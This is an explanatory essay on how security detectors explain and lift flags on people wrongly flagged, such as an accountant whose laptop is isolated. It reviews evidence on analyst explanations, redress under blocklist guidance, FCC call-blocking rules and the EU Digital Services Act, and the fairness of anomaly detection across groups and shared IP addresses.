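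Computing time is a weak reason not to check explanations. The slowest of the modified methods took about two seconds per explanation. At that speed, explaining all 1,099 daily flags in the earlier example would take less than 40 minutes, so an operator could run two methods and tell the analyst when they disagree.

A faithful explanation may also sound absurd. For the detector that had learned to rely on the time-to-live counter, a faithful explanation would cite that counter, and a more convincing one that cited something else would be false. Choosing an explanation method because experts find its answers sensible may therefore hide the detector's faults.

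### Whether explanations help analysts

Many evaluations only ask people what they think of an explanation. *PROVEX* (2025) describes software that turns a chain of suspicious events into short reasons, for example that a web server started a command shell, which it had never done before. An analyst could check such a reason at once, but the evidence that the software helps is a case study and feedback from the researchers' peers. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) relied on self-reports from 15 participants, and the researchers plan to measure behaviour in future work.

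*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured how accurately 12 analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated flags. Each person sorted 16, four with each style of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% when they saw the AI's confidence and could open a rationale beneath it. People read the written rationales quickly, but novices tended to trust them too much. Every flag came with some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any style is better than none. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

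Singh and colleagues tested 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Participants classified four flags with every feature shown and four with only the features an AI assistant had selected. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, while average confidence rose only from 79.9% to 84.6%. Participants reported using the AI's explanations about equally in both conditions, so the improvement seems to come from seeing fewer, better-chosen features rather than from having an explanation.

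One of the four flags in each set was a harmless event that the AI had misclassified as an attack, the closest match to the accountant's case. None of the 13 participants classified it correctly when shown every feature, but seven did when shown only the selected features. Nobody did when they could switch between the two views, although this condition always came last and they may have been tired. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that average accuracy can be a poor guide to how wrongly flagged people fare.

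*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment outside security in which participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the advice alone, while others saw it broken into parts with explanations. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

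Because the AI was usually right, these rates imply that overall accuracy still rose, from about 62% to 67%. If analysts responded in the same way to a detector whose flags are correct only 9% of the time, the explanations would reduce their accuracy from about 46% to 39%. Analysts who are used to false alarms would probably be more sceptical than the participants were, but an explanation that only makes a flag more persuasive is a bad addition to a detector that is usually wrong.

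Analysts seem open to such persuasion. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output from an AI if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions while sorting flags. They preferred a short reason and some context, such as whether this user had ever opened this file at this hour. For the accountant's flag, a note that she is travelling this week would probably help an analyst more than an exact Shapley value.

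Language models can put this kind of context into a few sentences. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2023 randomised trial in which Microsoft tested its own GPT-4 assistant on 149 novices. Those with the assistant were 7% more accurate overall and about 26% faster. Models have improved much since then, so a similar trial today might well find a larger benefit. Even if accuracy improves on average, a fluent summary of a wrong verdict could still persuade someone to accept it.

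The same survey covers a study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common purpose, at 31%, was to understand a command. This seems a fairly safe use, since the analyst gets help reading the evidence but still has to reach a verdict.

Human analysts also struggle to give reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann and colleagues (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. An analyst who rightly clears the accountant may therefore be unable to tell her why the detector flagged her, so the firm can't count on human review to supply the reason.

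Explanations can also shift analysts' attention away from the original signal and toward the explanation itself, as Singh and Mulgund found in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*. When analysts overrule the AI, they do so partly based on whether they could defend the decision later. If they expect criticism only for missed attacks, that concern could work against the accountant.

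### Who the explanations are for

Nearly all this research is about explaining detections to the security team. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) reviewed the literature and identified three groups that use explanations (model users, model designers and adversaries who want to attack the model), but did not include the people who are flagged.

*The Need for Practical Legal and Ethical Guidelines* (Pawlicka, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2023) reported that nobody had proposed guidelines specifically for explainable AI in intrusion detection, even though explaining a detector raises legal and ethical questions of its own. General data protection rules already applied, including those on explaining automated decisions. The paper offered recommendations that took account of different stakeholders' needs, as a starting point for regulators.

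More recent recommendations still concentrate on analysts. Rajhans advises designers to show uncertainty and to record which explanations an analyst viewed before acting. Rastogi and colleagues recommend storing every explanation with the time, the model version and its settings, so that somebody can reproduce it later. Such records would help the accountant too. If her firm waited a month and then generated an explanation with an updated model, the firm might give her a reason that played no part in the decision to flag her.

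## What a flagged person can be told and how a flag is lifted

A firm may have a faithful explanation of a flag and still refuse to share it, because an intruder could learn from it too. The worry is reasonable, since when software isolates an accountant's laptop at 3 a.m., the firm doesn't yet know whether she or a thief with her password will read the message. Some operators might conclude that it is safest to send no message.

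### The argument for secrecy

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. If operators explain their flags, attackers will learn to avoid the detector.
2. Attackers who avoid the detector will cause serious harm.
3. No partial disclosure avoids this harm.
4. Operators may therefore tell flagged people nothing.

Disclosure can help attackers adapt, and research shows that detailed explanations of a model's decisions can make the model easier to evade. But attackers can often learn without any explanation, by trying something and seeing whether it works. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that callers should learn at once when software blocks their calls, US phone companies and their suppliers objected that this would help bad actors adapt. In an order adopted in December 2020, the FCC (2021) replied that bad actors can already change their calling patterns rapidly,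 and are likely to switch numbers as soon as fewer of their calls connect. TransNexus' *Comments filed on FCC robocalling fourth FNPRM*, a vendor's summary of the debate, reports that a few participants said fraudsters know about the blocking anyway, while legitimate high-volume callers often don't.

That reply holds best for attackers who can fail many times. A robocaller can use up one number after another, but a thief with a single stolen password may get only one or two attempts before the firm resets it, and so would gain more from an explanation.

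The harm depends on what the thief learns. A thief who learns that the hour caused the flag can wait until the afternoon, but one who learns that the firm didn't recognise the device still has to get hold of the accountant's laptop. The operator also has to weigh the harm of telling people nothing. In the earlier example, ten flags in every eleven fell on harmless sessions, so a notice would reach about ten innocent people for each intruder. Those people can often correct the mistake with information the detector lacks, such as the fact that the accountant is travelling. The FCC made a similar comparison for phone calls and found that the benefit to legitimate callers more than offset the potential harm.

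The weakest part of the argument is the claim that any partial disclosure would cause the harm. The firm could tell the accountant that it has isolated her laptop because of an unusual login, give her a number to ring and promise a review within the hour. This message would reveal almost nothing about the detector's features or threshold, and an intruder whose connection had just been cut would already know most of its contents.

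Secrecy is much easier to justify when the operator is only monitoring. If a firm suspects an employee of copying client files but hasn't restricted their access, a notice could prompt the employee to delete the evidence, so the firm can reasonably wait until it has secured its records. Once it isolates the laptop, a guilty employee will probably guess why, so further secrecy mostly hurts innocent employees.

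Even if every message helped attackers a little, the firm would still have to weigh that help against the harm of telling the flagged person nothing. Vendors may also want secrecy for commercial reasons, but trade secrets matter mainly when someone claims a legal right of access to her data.

### Telling people in stages

An operator can release information in layers, adding detail as it becomes more confident about who is asking. For the accountant, the layers might look like this:

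| Stage | What she learns | What an intruder would gain |
|---|---|---|
| When the firm isolates the laptop | That the firm did it, whom to contact and when a review will happen | Very little |
| After she proves who she is | A broad reason, such as "unusual login" | Little, unless the intruder can pass the same check |
| If she disputes the flag | The recorded hour, address and device, and how often such flags are wrong | Some idea of which facts the detector uses |
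| Never directly; an independent reviewer sees it | The features, their weights and the threshold | Enough to plan around the detector, if the reviewer leaked it |

The identity check has to rely on something that a password thief is unlikely to have. A message to the accountant's work email may reach the thief, so a phone number that the firm already holds is better. An attacker who controlled many accounts could also collect the broad reasons given for flags and find a pattern in them. A firm can reduce that risk by choosing reasons from a few standard phrases, although this tells honest people less.

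The identity check can resolve a flag about a suspicious login, because the question is whether the accountant was the one who logged in. If the detector had found malicious software on her laptop, proving her identity wouldn't show that the laptop was safe, so an analyst would have to examine it.

### Getting off an email blocklist

People who fight spam have long had to decide how much to tell the senders they list. An email blocklist is a list of internet addresses or domain names, usually ones associated with spam, that mail servers can consult when filtering messages. The first public one appeared in 1997, and by 2012 more than 700 were in operation. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012; RFC 6471) sets out guidance for running them and represents the consensus of a research group on spam.

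The operator of a list should publish the criteria for adding and removing entries, and must follow them. The operator has to disclose the intent behind the list's methods, but need not disclose the precise algorithms or data. Lewis and Sergeant also recommend a public record of why each entry is on the list. The record may leave out anything that would help spammers, such as the location of a spam trap (an address set up to catch them). They acknowledge that abusers may be able to exploit a policy that is too explicit, but still recommend partial disclosure. Their recommendation counts against the claim that disclosing nothing is the only safe policy.

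Disclosing the criteria for a listing doesn't make them fair. Some list managers have added the addresses of people who insulted them, and the guidance doesn't treat these "spite listings" as inherently wrong if the list's policy announces the practice. It also allows lists to cover a whole range of addresses because a few of them sent spam, as long as they disclose this. A traveller on a shared mobile address could therefore have her email blocked because of a stranger's conduct, even when the list follows its published policy.

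The rules on removal are more helpful to her. Listings should normally expire, and quickly where the software can soon detect a repeat offence. A list should offer a private way to request removal and answer within two days, or seven at most, unless it has already told the person that further discussion won't help. If removals depend on people, more than one administrator should be able to make them, so that one administrator's holiday doesn't delay a removal. A list must not charge for removal, because doing so comes "perilously close" to extortion.

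Many list operators remove any address on request, "no questions asked". They can put it back if the spam resumes, and they limit repeated requests to discourage abuse. Lewis and Sergeant say that this corrects mistakes quickly and prevents many disputes. They give no figures on how often removals are justified or how many operators follow their guidance, which isn't a binding standard.

Removal with "no questions asked" works because a wrong removal does little harm. Mail servers receive some more spam until the sender is listed again. A thief who could release the accountant's laptop in the same way might copy every client's tax file in ten minutes. Her firm could release the laptop just as quickly, but it would at least have to check that she is the person logging in.

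### Redress for blocked phone calls

US phone companies use analytics to block calls that look unwanted or illegal. If they offer callers a way to object, a legal safe harbour gives them some protection from liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules when they block the wrong calls. This is separate from the immunity that US law gives some makers of filtering software.

Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, a company can block calls without letting its customers opt out only if a call pattern is "highly likely to be illegal". It must have a process for establishing this before it starts blocking, and human oversight afterwards. It must also tell customers that it blocks such calls, apply its analytics without discrimination, and stop blocking as soon as it knows the calls are likely to be lawful. It doesn't have to investigate every call, only the pattern.

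When a phone company blocks a call based on analytics, it must immediately send a code back through the network to the caller. The FCC rejected a proposal to require notice before blocking, because the delay would prevent companies from responding quickly to suspicious calls. It also declined to require a detailed reason in the code, since callers can get one when they complain. Honest callers therefore learn of the block at once and can object, without the code revealing much to fraudsters beyond the fact that the call failed.

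The first codes for blocked calls were not much use to honest callers. One simply gave the status "Decline", and another could have carried contact details but in practice didn't. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), the FCC chose a single replacement for internet-based networks, which reads "Network Blocked" and includes a contact for complaints. One company had told the FCC that it needed 10 to 20 hours to diagnose a single mistaken block and open a complaint with the right phone company. A notice that doesn't identify who did the blocking can leave the person wrongly blocked to do most of the work of correcting the mistake.

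Each company that blocks calls must publish a single point of contact and handle good-faith complaints free of charge. It must give the caller a status update within 24 hours. It may continue to block while it investigates, but must promptly stop if it finds that it made a mistake. Customers with opt-in or opt-out blocking can also request a list of the calls the company blocked in the previous 28 days, which it must supply within three business days.

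The rules set no deadline for a final decision on mistaken blocking, but the industry has proposed one. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026) commits participating companies to decide at least 95% of valid requests within two business days, or one business day for critical calls such as medical notices and fraud alerts. It also says companies shouldn't make callers create an account or buy anything. USTelecom, a trade association, doesn't report how often companies keep these promises.

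The evidence that mistakes are rare is also weak. AT&T told the FCC that one of its blocking programmes had produced "only a small handful of complaints", and that fewer than ten had required it to correct anything. The FCC treated this as evidence against widespread overblocking. But in the same order, it justified requiring immediate notice partly because legitimate callers may otherwise not know why their calls fail. People who don't know that software has blocked them are unlikely to complain, so the number of complaints before the notice requirement is a poor measure of how many mistakes there were.

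### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires fuller reasons than the phone rules do, but only from some online services. Internet access providers and services that temporarily store copies of web content must be open about their policies, but they don't have to justify individual restrictions or hear appeals (Husovec, 2024, *Fair Moderation Process*). If a mobile carrier cut the accountant off, the Act wouldn't entitle her to an explanation.

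Hosting services, which store information for their users, have further duties. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), applies when such a service suspends an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must send the user a statement of reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The statement must identify the facts and the legal or contractual ground, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision. It must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". That wording probably lets a service withhold an exact threshold, but citing only "security reasons" would seldom be enough. Husovec notes that software may write the statement.

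A service owes no statement if it lacks the user's electronic contact details, if it acts on an official order that meets the Act's requirements, or if it has removed deceptive high-volume commercial content, which mostly means spam from bots. The FCC makes a comparable exception for calls that appear to come from numbers nobody should be using, such as invalid ones. Both sets of rules allow silence when the sender is unlikely to be innocent. That reasoning wouldn't excuse not telling a user that a login at an odd hour was flagged, because most such flags fall on legitimate users.

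Article 17 may not apply every time a service locks an account for security reasons. When a service suspends an account it thinks a thief has taken over, it is responding to the login, not to anything the user stored or posted. Husovec argues that the Act's definition of content moderation covers users' behaviour as well as their content, which would support a wider reading, but regulators and courts have yet to interpret much of Article 17.

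Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' information to the public. Small firms are generally exempt. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't be made by automation alone. If a complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't justify the suspension, the platform must reverse it "without undue delay". A user can also go to a certified outside body at little or no cost. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, but its decision can't bind the platform.

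The Act sets no fixed deadline for a platform to answer a complaint, and requires only that the platform handle it in a "timely" manner. The Act also uses "timely" for decisions on reports of illegal content, and Husovec explains that legislators deliberately left the word undefined there, despite proposals in the European Parliament for a 24-hour limit. A flexible standard suits difficult disputes about speech better than it suits a locked-out worker with a deadline.

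The Act makes it possible to find out how well complaints work. Platforms above the small-firm threshold must publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed, along with indicators of their automated tools' error rates. Reversals include only the mistakes that someone challenged, but employees would learn far more than most do now if an operator published the same figures for its detector.

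### What would have helped by morning

None of these schemes applies to an employer that isolates an employee's laptop. The accountant's firm could still adopt any of them as its own policy, but each would have very different results for someone cut off at 3 a.m.

| Policy modelled on | When she learns what happened | When she gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Email blocklists | When she checks the list | At once if she can remove the block herself; otherwise within two to seven days |
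| US call blocking | At once | A status update within 24 hours; under the industry target, usually a decision within two business days |
| Digital Services Act | The same day | No fixed deadline from the platform; normally up to 90 days from an outside body |

Only the blocklists' self-service removal would have reconnected her before the filing deadline. Immediate notice, as in the call-blocking rules, would have let her stop trying to repair her connection and ask a colleague to file, or at least warn the client. Reasons that arrived later that day would have come too late for the filing, but they and a human review could still matter if the flag stayed on her record.

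The firm could text her as soon as it isolates the laptop and let her confirm the login through a separate device. It could then restore access only to the filing service until an analyst has checked the rest. A thief who had also stolen her phone might be able to confirm the login, but wouldn't reach the other clients' records. If the confirmation failed, she would need to reach someone on duty with the authority to reconnect her, because a promise to respond within one business day wouldn't help her before the office opens.

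## What fair flagging means and what has been measured

A quick way to lift a flag helps anyone flagged by mistake, but some people may need it far more often than others. Suppose the accountant's firm finds that its detector flags employees who connect from Lagos five times as often as those who connect from London. Thieves may be using the Lagos accounts more often, or the detector may have too little data on Lagos logins to recognise normal ones. To judge whether it is treating these employees unfairly, the firm must first decide what to equalise, and the usual choices conflict with one another.

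### Four definitions of equal treatment

Take two groups of people, A and B, and write P(flag | A) for the probability that the detector flags a session from group A. Four common definitions of fairness are:

- Equal flag rates: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B). The detector flags the same share of each group's sessions.
- Equal false positive rates: P(flag | harmless, A) = P(flag | harmless, B). Someone who has done nothing wrong runs the same risk of a flag in either group.
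- Equal precision: P(malicious | flag, A) = P(malicious | flag, B). A flag is equally good evidence of an attack in either group.
- Individual fairness: |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y). Here s is the suspicion score, d measures how much two sessions differ in ways that matter for security, and K is a constant. Sessions that are alike in the relevant ways must get similar scores.

*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) bases the case for equal flag rates on luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for bad luck they didn't choose. It also points out that equal flag rates aren't enough, because a firm could achieve them by flagging 1% of each group at random, or by catching real intruders in one group while flagging people at random in the other. The paper therefore argues that a detector should also catch the same share of true cases in each group. In intrusion detection,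 this protects the groups equally, because the holder of a hijacked account is usually the thief's victim.

Individual fairness doesn't require the firm to sort people into groups, but whether a detector counts as fair depends on how the firm defines d. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) uses a related definition, under which a detector is fair if, given a case's incriminating features, neither group membership nor any irrelevant feature changes the result. Either definition can be hard to apply to the accountant's shared mobile address. Thieves often connect from unfamiliar addresses, so the address is relevant, but it may also reveal which country she is in.

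### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 sessions, and 100 of A's sessions and 10 of B's are malicious. In both groups, the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 99 | about 100 |
| Flag rate | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

Innocent people in the two groups run the same risk, yet a flag in A is right about half the time and a flag in B is nearly always wrong. The cause is the difference in base rates. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives

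f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × d,

where f is the false positive rate, b the base rate, v the precision and d now stands for the detection rate. If v and d are the same in both groups but b differs, f has to differ too, unless the detector never flags a harmless session or never catches an attack. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017.

To bring B's precision up to A's, the firm would have to cut B's false positive rate to about 0.1%. An innocent person in A would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as one in B. If the firm raised the threshold for B, it would probably also miss some attacks there, leaving B's account holders less protected. The firm could instead lower A's precision to 8% by increasing the number of harmless sessions it flags there from 99 to about 1,000, but this would benefit nobody. To equalize flag rates, the firm would have to flag 80 more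 sessions in B, and at least 79 of them would be harmless because only one attack there is still undetected.

The conflict also arises with common events. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, precision was fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. The group with the higher false positive rate had a lower miss rate (28.2% compared with 52.6%), and changing the common threshold never closed the gap.

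An operator therefore has to choose, and the choice should depend on what follows a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that only prompts a second look, while equal false positive rates matter most for a decision to detain someone. Isolating a laptop is far less serious than detention, but a mistake also harms an innocent person directly. Equal false positive rates therefore seem the best standard for containment. Unequal precision is easier to accept if the analyst knows about it and, when someone in group B is flagged, suspects the detector more than the person.

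### Flagged for being unusual

Anomaly detectors pose a special fairness problem because they flag what is rare, and members of a minority are rare by definition. Shekhar and colleagues warn that such software can treat social minorities as statistical anomalies. In their simulation, the more one group outnumbered the other, the higher the smaller group's anomaly scores became and the more often the detector flagged its members.

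This happens, for example, in a common design called an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the event from them. The suspicion score of an event x is the squared error between x and its reconstruction G(x), s(x) = ‖x − G(x)‖². Training reduces the total error over all events. If 95 logins in 100 come from people who work office hours, the network can reduce the total most by learning to reconstruct their logins. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) explains that the smaller group contributes less to the total, so its reconstruction errors may stay systematically higher.

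Deleting ethnicity or religion from the data doesn't solve this, because other features can stand in for them. A Muslim employee may work late during Ramadan, and someone who is blind may use software that nobody else in the office has installed. Comparing people with their own past behaviour instead of their colleagues' would help in both cases, once the detector has enough data. It would do little for a new employee or someone just back from parental leave, who has no recent history.

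Being in a minority can lead to more flags or fewer, depending on the detector. Ding and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 with the same share of true outliers, then randomly deleted up to 80% of one group and tested four detectors. An isolation forest, which scores events by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest, flagged the smaller group much more often, and a larger share of those flags were false. An autoencoder had the same fault to a lesser degree. But local outlier factor, which compares each event with its nearest neighbours, flagged the smaller group less. As that group thinned out, its true outliers no longer stood out from their neighbours, and more of the false flags fell on the larger group. If an operator used such a detector, members of the minority would be interrupted less often, but a thief using one of their accounts would be less likely to be discovered.

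The fourth detector, FairOD, treated the groups equally in that test, but its false positive rate for one group rose when the researchers split that group into many small subgroups. None of the four detectors was fair in every test. An operator can't infer from a detector's method that it is fair, even if its designers built it to be fair.

Operators who want fewer false flags usually raise the threshold, which can widen the relative gap between groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) counted how many screening attributes people in a census dataset matched. Asian and Pacific Islander men averaged 3.68 matches and Black women 1.49. With a threshold of three matches, the screening flagged 69.6% of the men and 16.9% of the women, a ratio of about four. With a threshold of six, it flagged 19.5% and 0.6%, a ratio of about 30. At seven, the ratio was 107, although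 this implies that only one of the 1,399 women reached the threshold.

Whether this counts as getting worse depends on the measure. As the threshold rose from three to six, the difference between the groups fell from about 53 percentage points to 19, and both groups received far fewer flags. Raising the threshold may therefore benefit both groups while making the remaining flags more unevenly split between them.

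### Fairer detectors and what they cost

A firm could try to correct a disparity by giving each group its own threshold. But then it would treat two identical logins differently because of, say, the users' ethnicity, and Shekhar and colleagues note that the law often forbids this in employment. Their own detector uses group membership only during training. It minimises

L = α × L_reconstruction + (1 − α) × L_parity + γ × L_ranking.

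The first term is the autoencoder's ordinary error. L_parity is the correlation between suspicion scores and group membership, so minimising it brings the groups' flag rates closer. L_ranking penalises the detector for ranking a group's members differently from an ordinary autoencoder, which discourages it from achieving parity by flagging people at random. The constants α and γ set how much each term counts.

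On six datasets, this improved the researchers' measure of equal flag rates ninefold over the ordinary autoencoder. Detection stayed about as good, and sometimes improved because the detector flagged fewer harmless members of the minority. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern for software that detects anomalies in networks of people or accounts. Its method narrowed the gaps between groups on three real datasets, while accuracy fell slightly in some cases and rose in others.

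These results don't show that intrusion detection could be made fair with almost no loss in detection performance. Two of the six FairOD datasets were synthetic, and the others concerned income, credit, abusive tweets and online advertisements. About 5% of the cases were outliers, 500 times the base rate of 0.01% in the earlier example. Shekhar and colleagues also measured detection by how well the software ranked all the cases, but a security team has time to look only at the very top of the list. A small change there could let several attacks through while hardly affecting the overall measure.

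The number of attacks missed under equal flag rates also depends on how much the base rates differ. In the two-group example, the detector raises about 298 flags. If the firm can't review more and wants equal flag rates, each group gets 149, which is 40 fewer for A. If those 40 were as accurate as A's other flags, the firm would miss about 19 more attacks in A and catch at most one more in B. It would miss fewer if the detector dropped its least certain flags first, but the loss would still be large.

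Ding and colleagues suggest that it could be appropriate to penalise groups at different rates when there is evidence that their base rates differ. Applying this to intrusion detection needs care for two reasons. First, operators learn about attacks partly from flags, so a firm that examines Lagos logins more closely will find more of the attacks there, and training on those findings can strengthen the original bias. Second, a group's base rate may be high only because thieves target it. If criminals target the accounts of older employees, those employees have a good claim to extra protection but have done nothing to deserve extra interruptions.

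### What happens to people who share an address

The best measurements of unequal treatment concern internet addresses. The older version of internet addressing, still in wide use, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so mobile carriers like the accountant's share them among customers through carrier-grade NAT (network address translation). Customers don't choose this sharing and usually don't know about it.

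In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Giotsas and Fayed examined how Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for about a fifth of all websites, treats these people. They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 addresses that carriers share among customers, 180,000 that belong to VPNs and similar services, and nearly 900,000 that serve one subscriber each. The classifier sorted 98% of the test addresses correctly.

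Cloudflare's software also scores each web request for signs that it came from a bot. The median share of requests it labelled as coming from bots was almost the same for carrier-shared addresses (4.8%) and others (4.7%). The mean was much lower for the shared addresses (7% against 13.1%) because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic. Yet the shared addresses were rate-limited three times as often. Rate limiting caps how many requests an address may make in a given time.

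The bot scores therefore don't explain the difference. Cloudflare's customers, who run the websites, write their own rules for limiting traffic, and Giotsas and Fayed think these rules probably catch legitimate users because so many people share an address. A limit of 100 requests a minute per address never affects someone who makes ten from their own address, but 20 such people sharing one address will exceed it. None of them has behaved differently from the person with their own address, so the rule fails the test of individual fairness even though it is the same for everyone.

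The threefold figure compares addresses. An address with hundreds of users sends more requests, so the gap for each request may be smaller, though one limit on such an address can slow down hundreds of people. The figures show a clear disparity, but they don't give a false positive rate for either kind of address, because Giotsas and Fayed didn't report how many of the limited requests were legitimate, and a bot score is Cloudflare's own estimate.

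This disparity probably affects Africa, Central Asia and Southeast Asia more heavily, because carrier-grade NAT is common there. African addresses also appear to have more users each than those elsewhere. Giotsas and Fayed link this to the allocation of addresses decades ago, when organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks. They didn't publish rate-limiting figures by country, so the regional harm is an inference from where address sharing is common.

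*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, a 2026 follow-up by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, complicates the explanation. It analysed a day of Cloudflare traffic from about 196 million addresses, after removing bots. Worldwide, 5% of addresses sent 55% of the requests. In Zimbabwe, 5% of addresses sent 83%, and four of the five countries with the most concentrated traffic were in sub-Saharan Africa. But the concentration of a country's traffic had little to do with its number of addresses per person, and the paper found no significant link with mobile use. A single dominant provider didn't explain it either, since Syria and Cuba each have one and their traffic is among the most evenly spread.

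Their measure captures how unevenly a country's users are spread over its addresses, so a country where every address served exactly 500 people would score zero. Scarcity could still cause widespread sharing without affecting these scores. The study does undermine the idea that an operator could correct for the problem with a simple list of poor or mobile-heavy countries. Habib and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify the most exposed users in advance, and that those users bear no responsibility for their exposure.

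### Blocklists, Tor and whole countries

Blocklists can prolong the harm. When a carrier moves an address from one customer to another, the new customer may inherit a listing caused by the previous one. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, examined 151 public lists and found that 53% to 60% contained addresses used by several people, either at once or in turn. A listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users for up to 44 days.

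Those are the extremes. According to *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), an account of the same research from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, 68% of the listed addresses with simultaneous users had only two that the researchers could see. The researchers counted only people using the file-sharing program BitTorrent, so the true numbers were probably higher. Within two days, list operators removed 77% of the addresses that pass from customer to customer, but only 60% of those that people share at the same time. The researchers proposed a separate "greylist" of reused addresses. An operator could ask users of a greylisted address for a password or a code instead of refusing the connection, which would have been better for the accountant.

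People who use Tor share addresses by choice. Tor hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through three volunteers' computers, so the site sees only the address of the last one, the exit node. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, 2016) compared connections made through Tor with ordinary ones. At least 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor users from their home pages, and at least 1.3 million addresses that accepted ordinary connections refused those from Tor. The study tested only whether people could connect and load a home page, so its figures leave out sites that let Tor users in but stop them from logging in or posting. The figures are also ten years old and may not describe today's web.

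Some of these websites had chosen to block Tor, perhaps to prevent spam. Others used software that blocked an exit node after somebody abused it, which also blocked everyone else using that node. A site can defend a deliberate block by pointing to the abuse it receives, although the block also shuts out people who need Tor to escape censorship. An automatic block is harder to defend if the operator doesn't realise how many people it affects.

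Blocking an entire country is an even more deliberate choice. It treats everyone there as a suspect, and it would lock out the accountant if a client sent her there at short notice. A firm with no staff or clients in a country may see little reason to accept logins from it, and a blanket block takes little effort and is easy to explain. But asking for further proof of identity would deal with most of the same risk. Even a carefully targeted address block can reach much further than planned. Habib and colleagues recount that in 2022 Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block the addresses of certain websites. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, and people in Austria lost access to thousands of unrelated sites.

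### Little evidence on behaviour analytics

The accountant's flag most likely came from behaviour analytics, and there is little published evidence on whether such systems treat people unequally. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe the software that Google has used since 2018 to look for employees who misuse their access and attackers who have taken over an employee's account. They write that they check whether certain categories of employees are over-represented among the final detections and have confirmed that they aren't, but they don't name the categories or give any figures.

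Even with figures, such a check would cover only part of what fairness requires. Over-representation among detections shows whether people in some categories are flagged more often. It can't show whether innocent people in each category are equally likely to be flagged, or whether the software misses more attacks on some categories than on others.

Facade's design could lead it to wrongly flag some employees more often than others, which is worth testing. It scores an event by how well it fits the employee's role, colleagues and projects, using meetings and code reviews among other records. It also discards a suspicious event if enough people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. That sensibly removes many false alarms, but it helps an employee with many close counterparts more than one who has an unusual job or works mostly alone. The effect on employees may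 be tiny, since the software's false positive rate is below 0.01%, and Google collects only corporate activity and leaves out private meetings.

Other kinds of monitoring carry more obvious risks. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on employees who harm their employers, deliberately or by accident. The warning signs in that literature include financial hardship, resentment and psychological traits. The paper recommends tuning detection tools to relevant psychological and behavioural indicators to make monitoring more focused, and warns against collecting too much data. Yet financial hardship is more common in some groups than others, and software could flag signs of depression or autism as disloyalty. An employer who adds such indicators without testing them by group puts employees at considerable risk of being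 flagged unfairly.

### When a disparity is wrong

An operator that applies one rule to everyone still has to justify the burden on the people it flags. Suppose the rule flags anyone who logs in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address, whatever their sex or religion. Treating everyone alike is a good answer to an accusation of prejudice. But if the rule mostly interrupts people who did nothing to raise the risk, the operator needs a reason for placing the burden of everyone's security on them.

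A disparity seems easiest to justify when it reflects a real difference in risk, inconveniences each person only slightly and would be hard to avoid. Asking for an extra code when someone logs in from a new country probably meets that standard. A disparity seems hardest to justify when the operator could easily remove it. For example, a website that counts requests per logged-in user rather than per address would stop penalising people whose carrier has them share an address, at least once they had logged in. Operators also have less excuse for not knowing which addresses are shared, now that researchers have published ways to recognise them.

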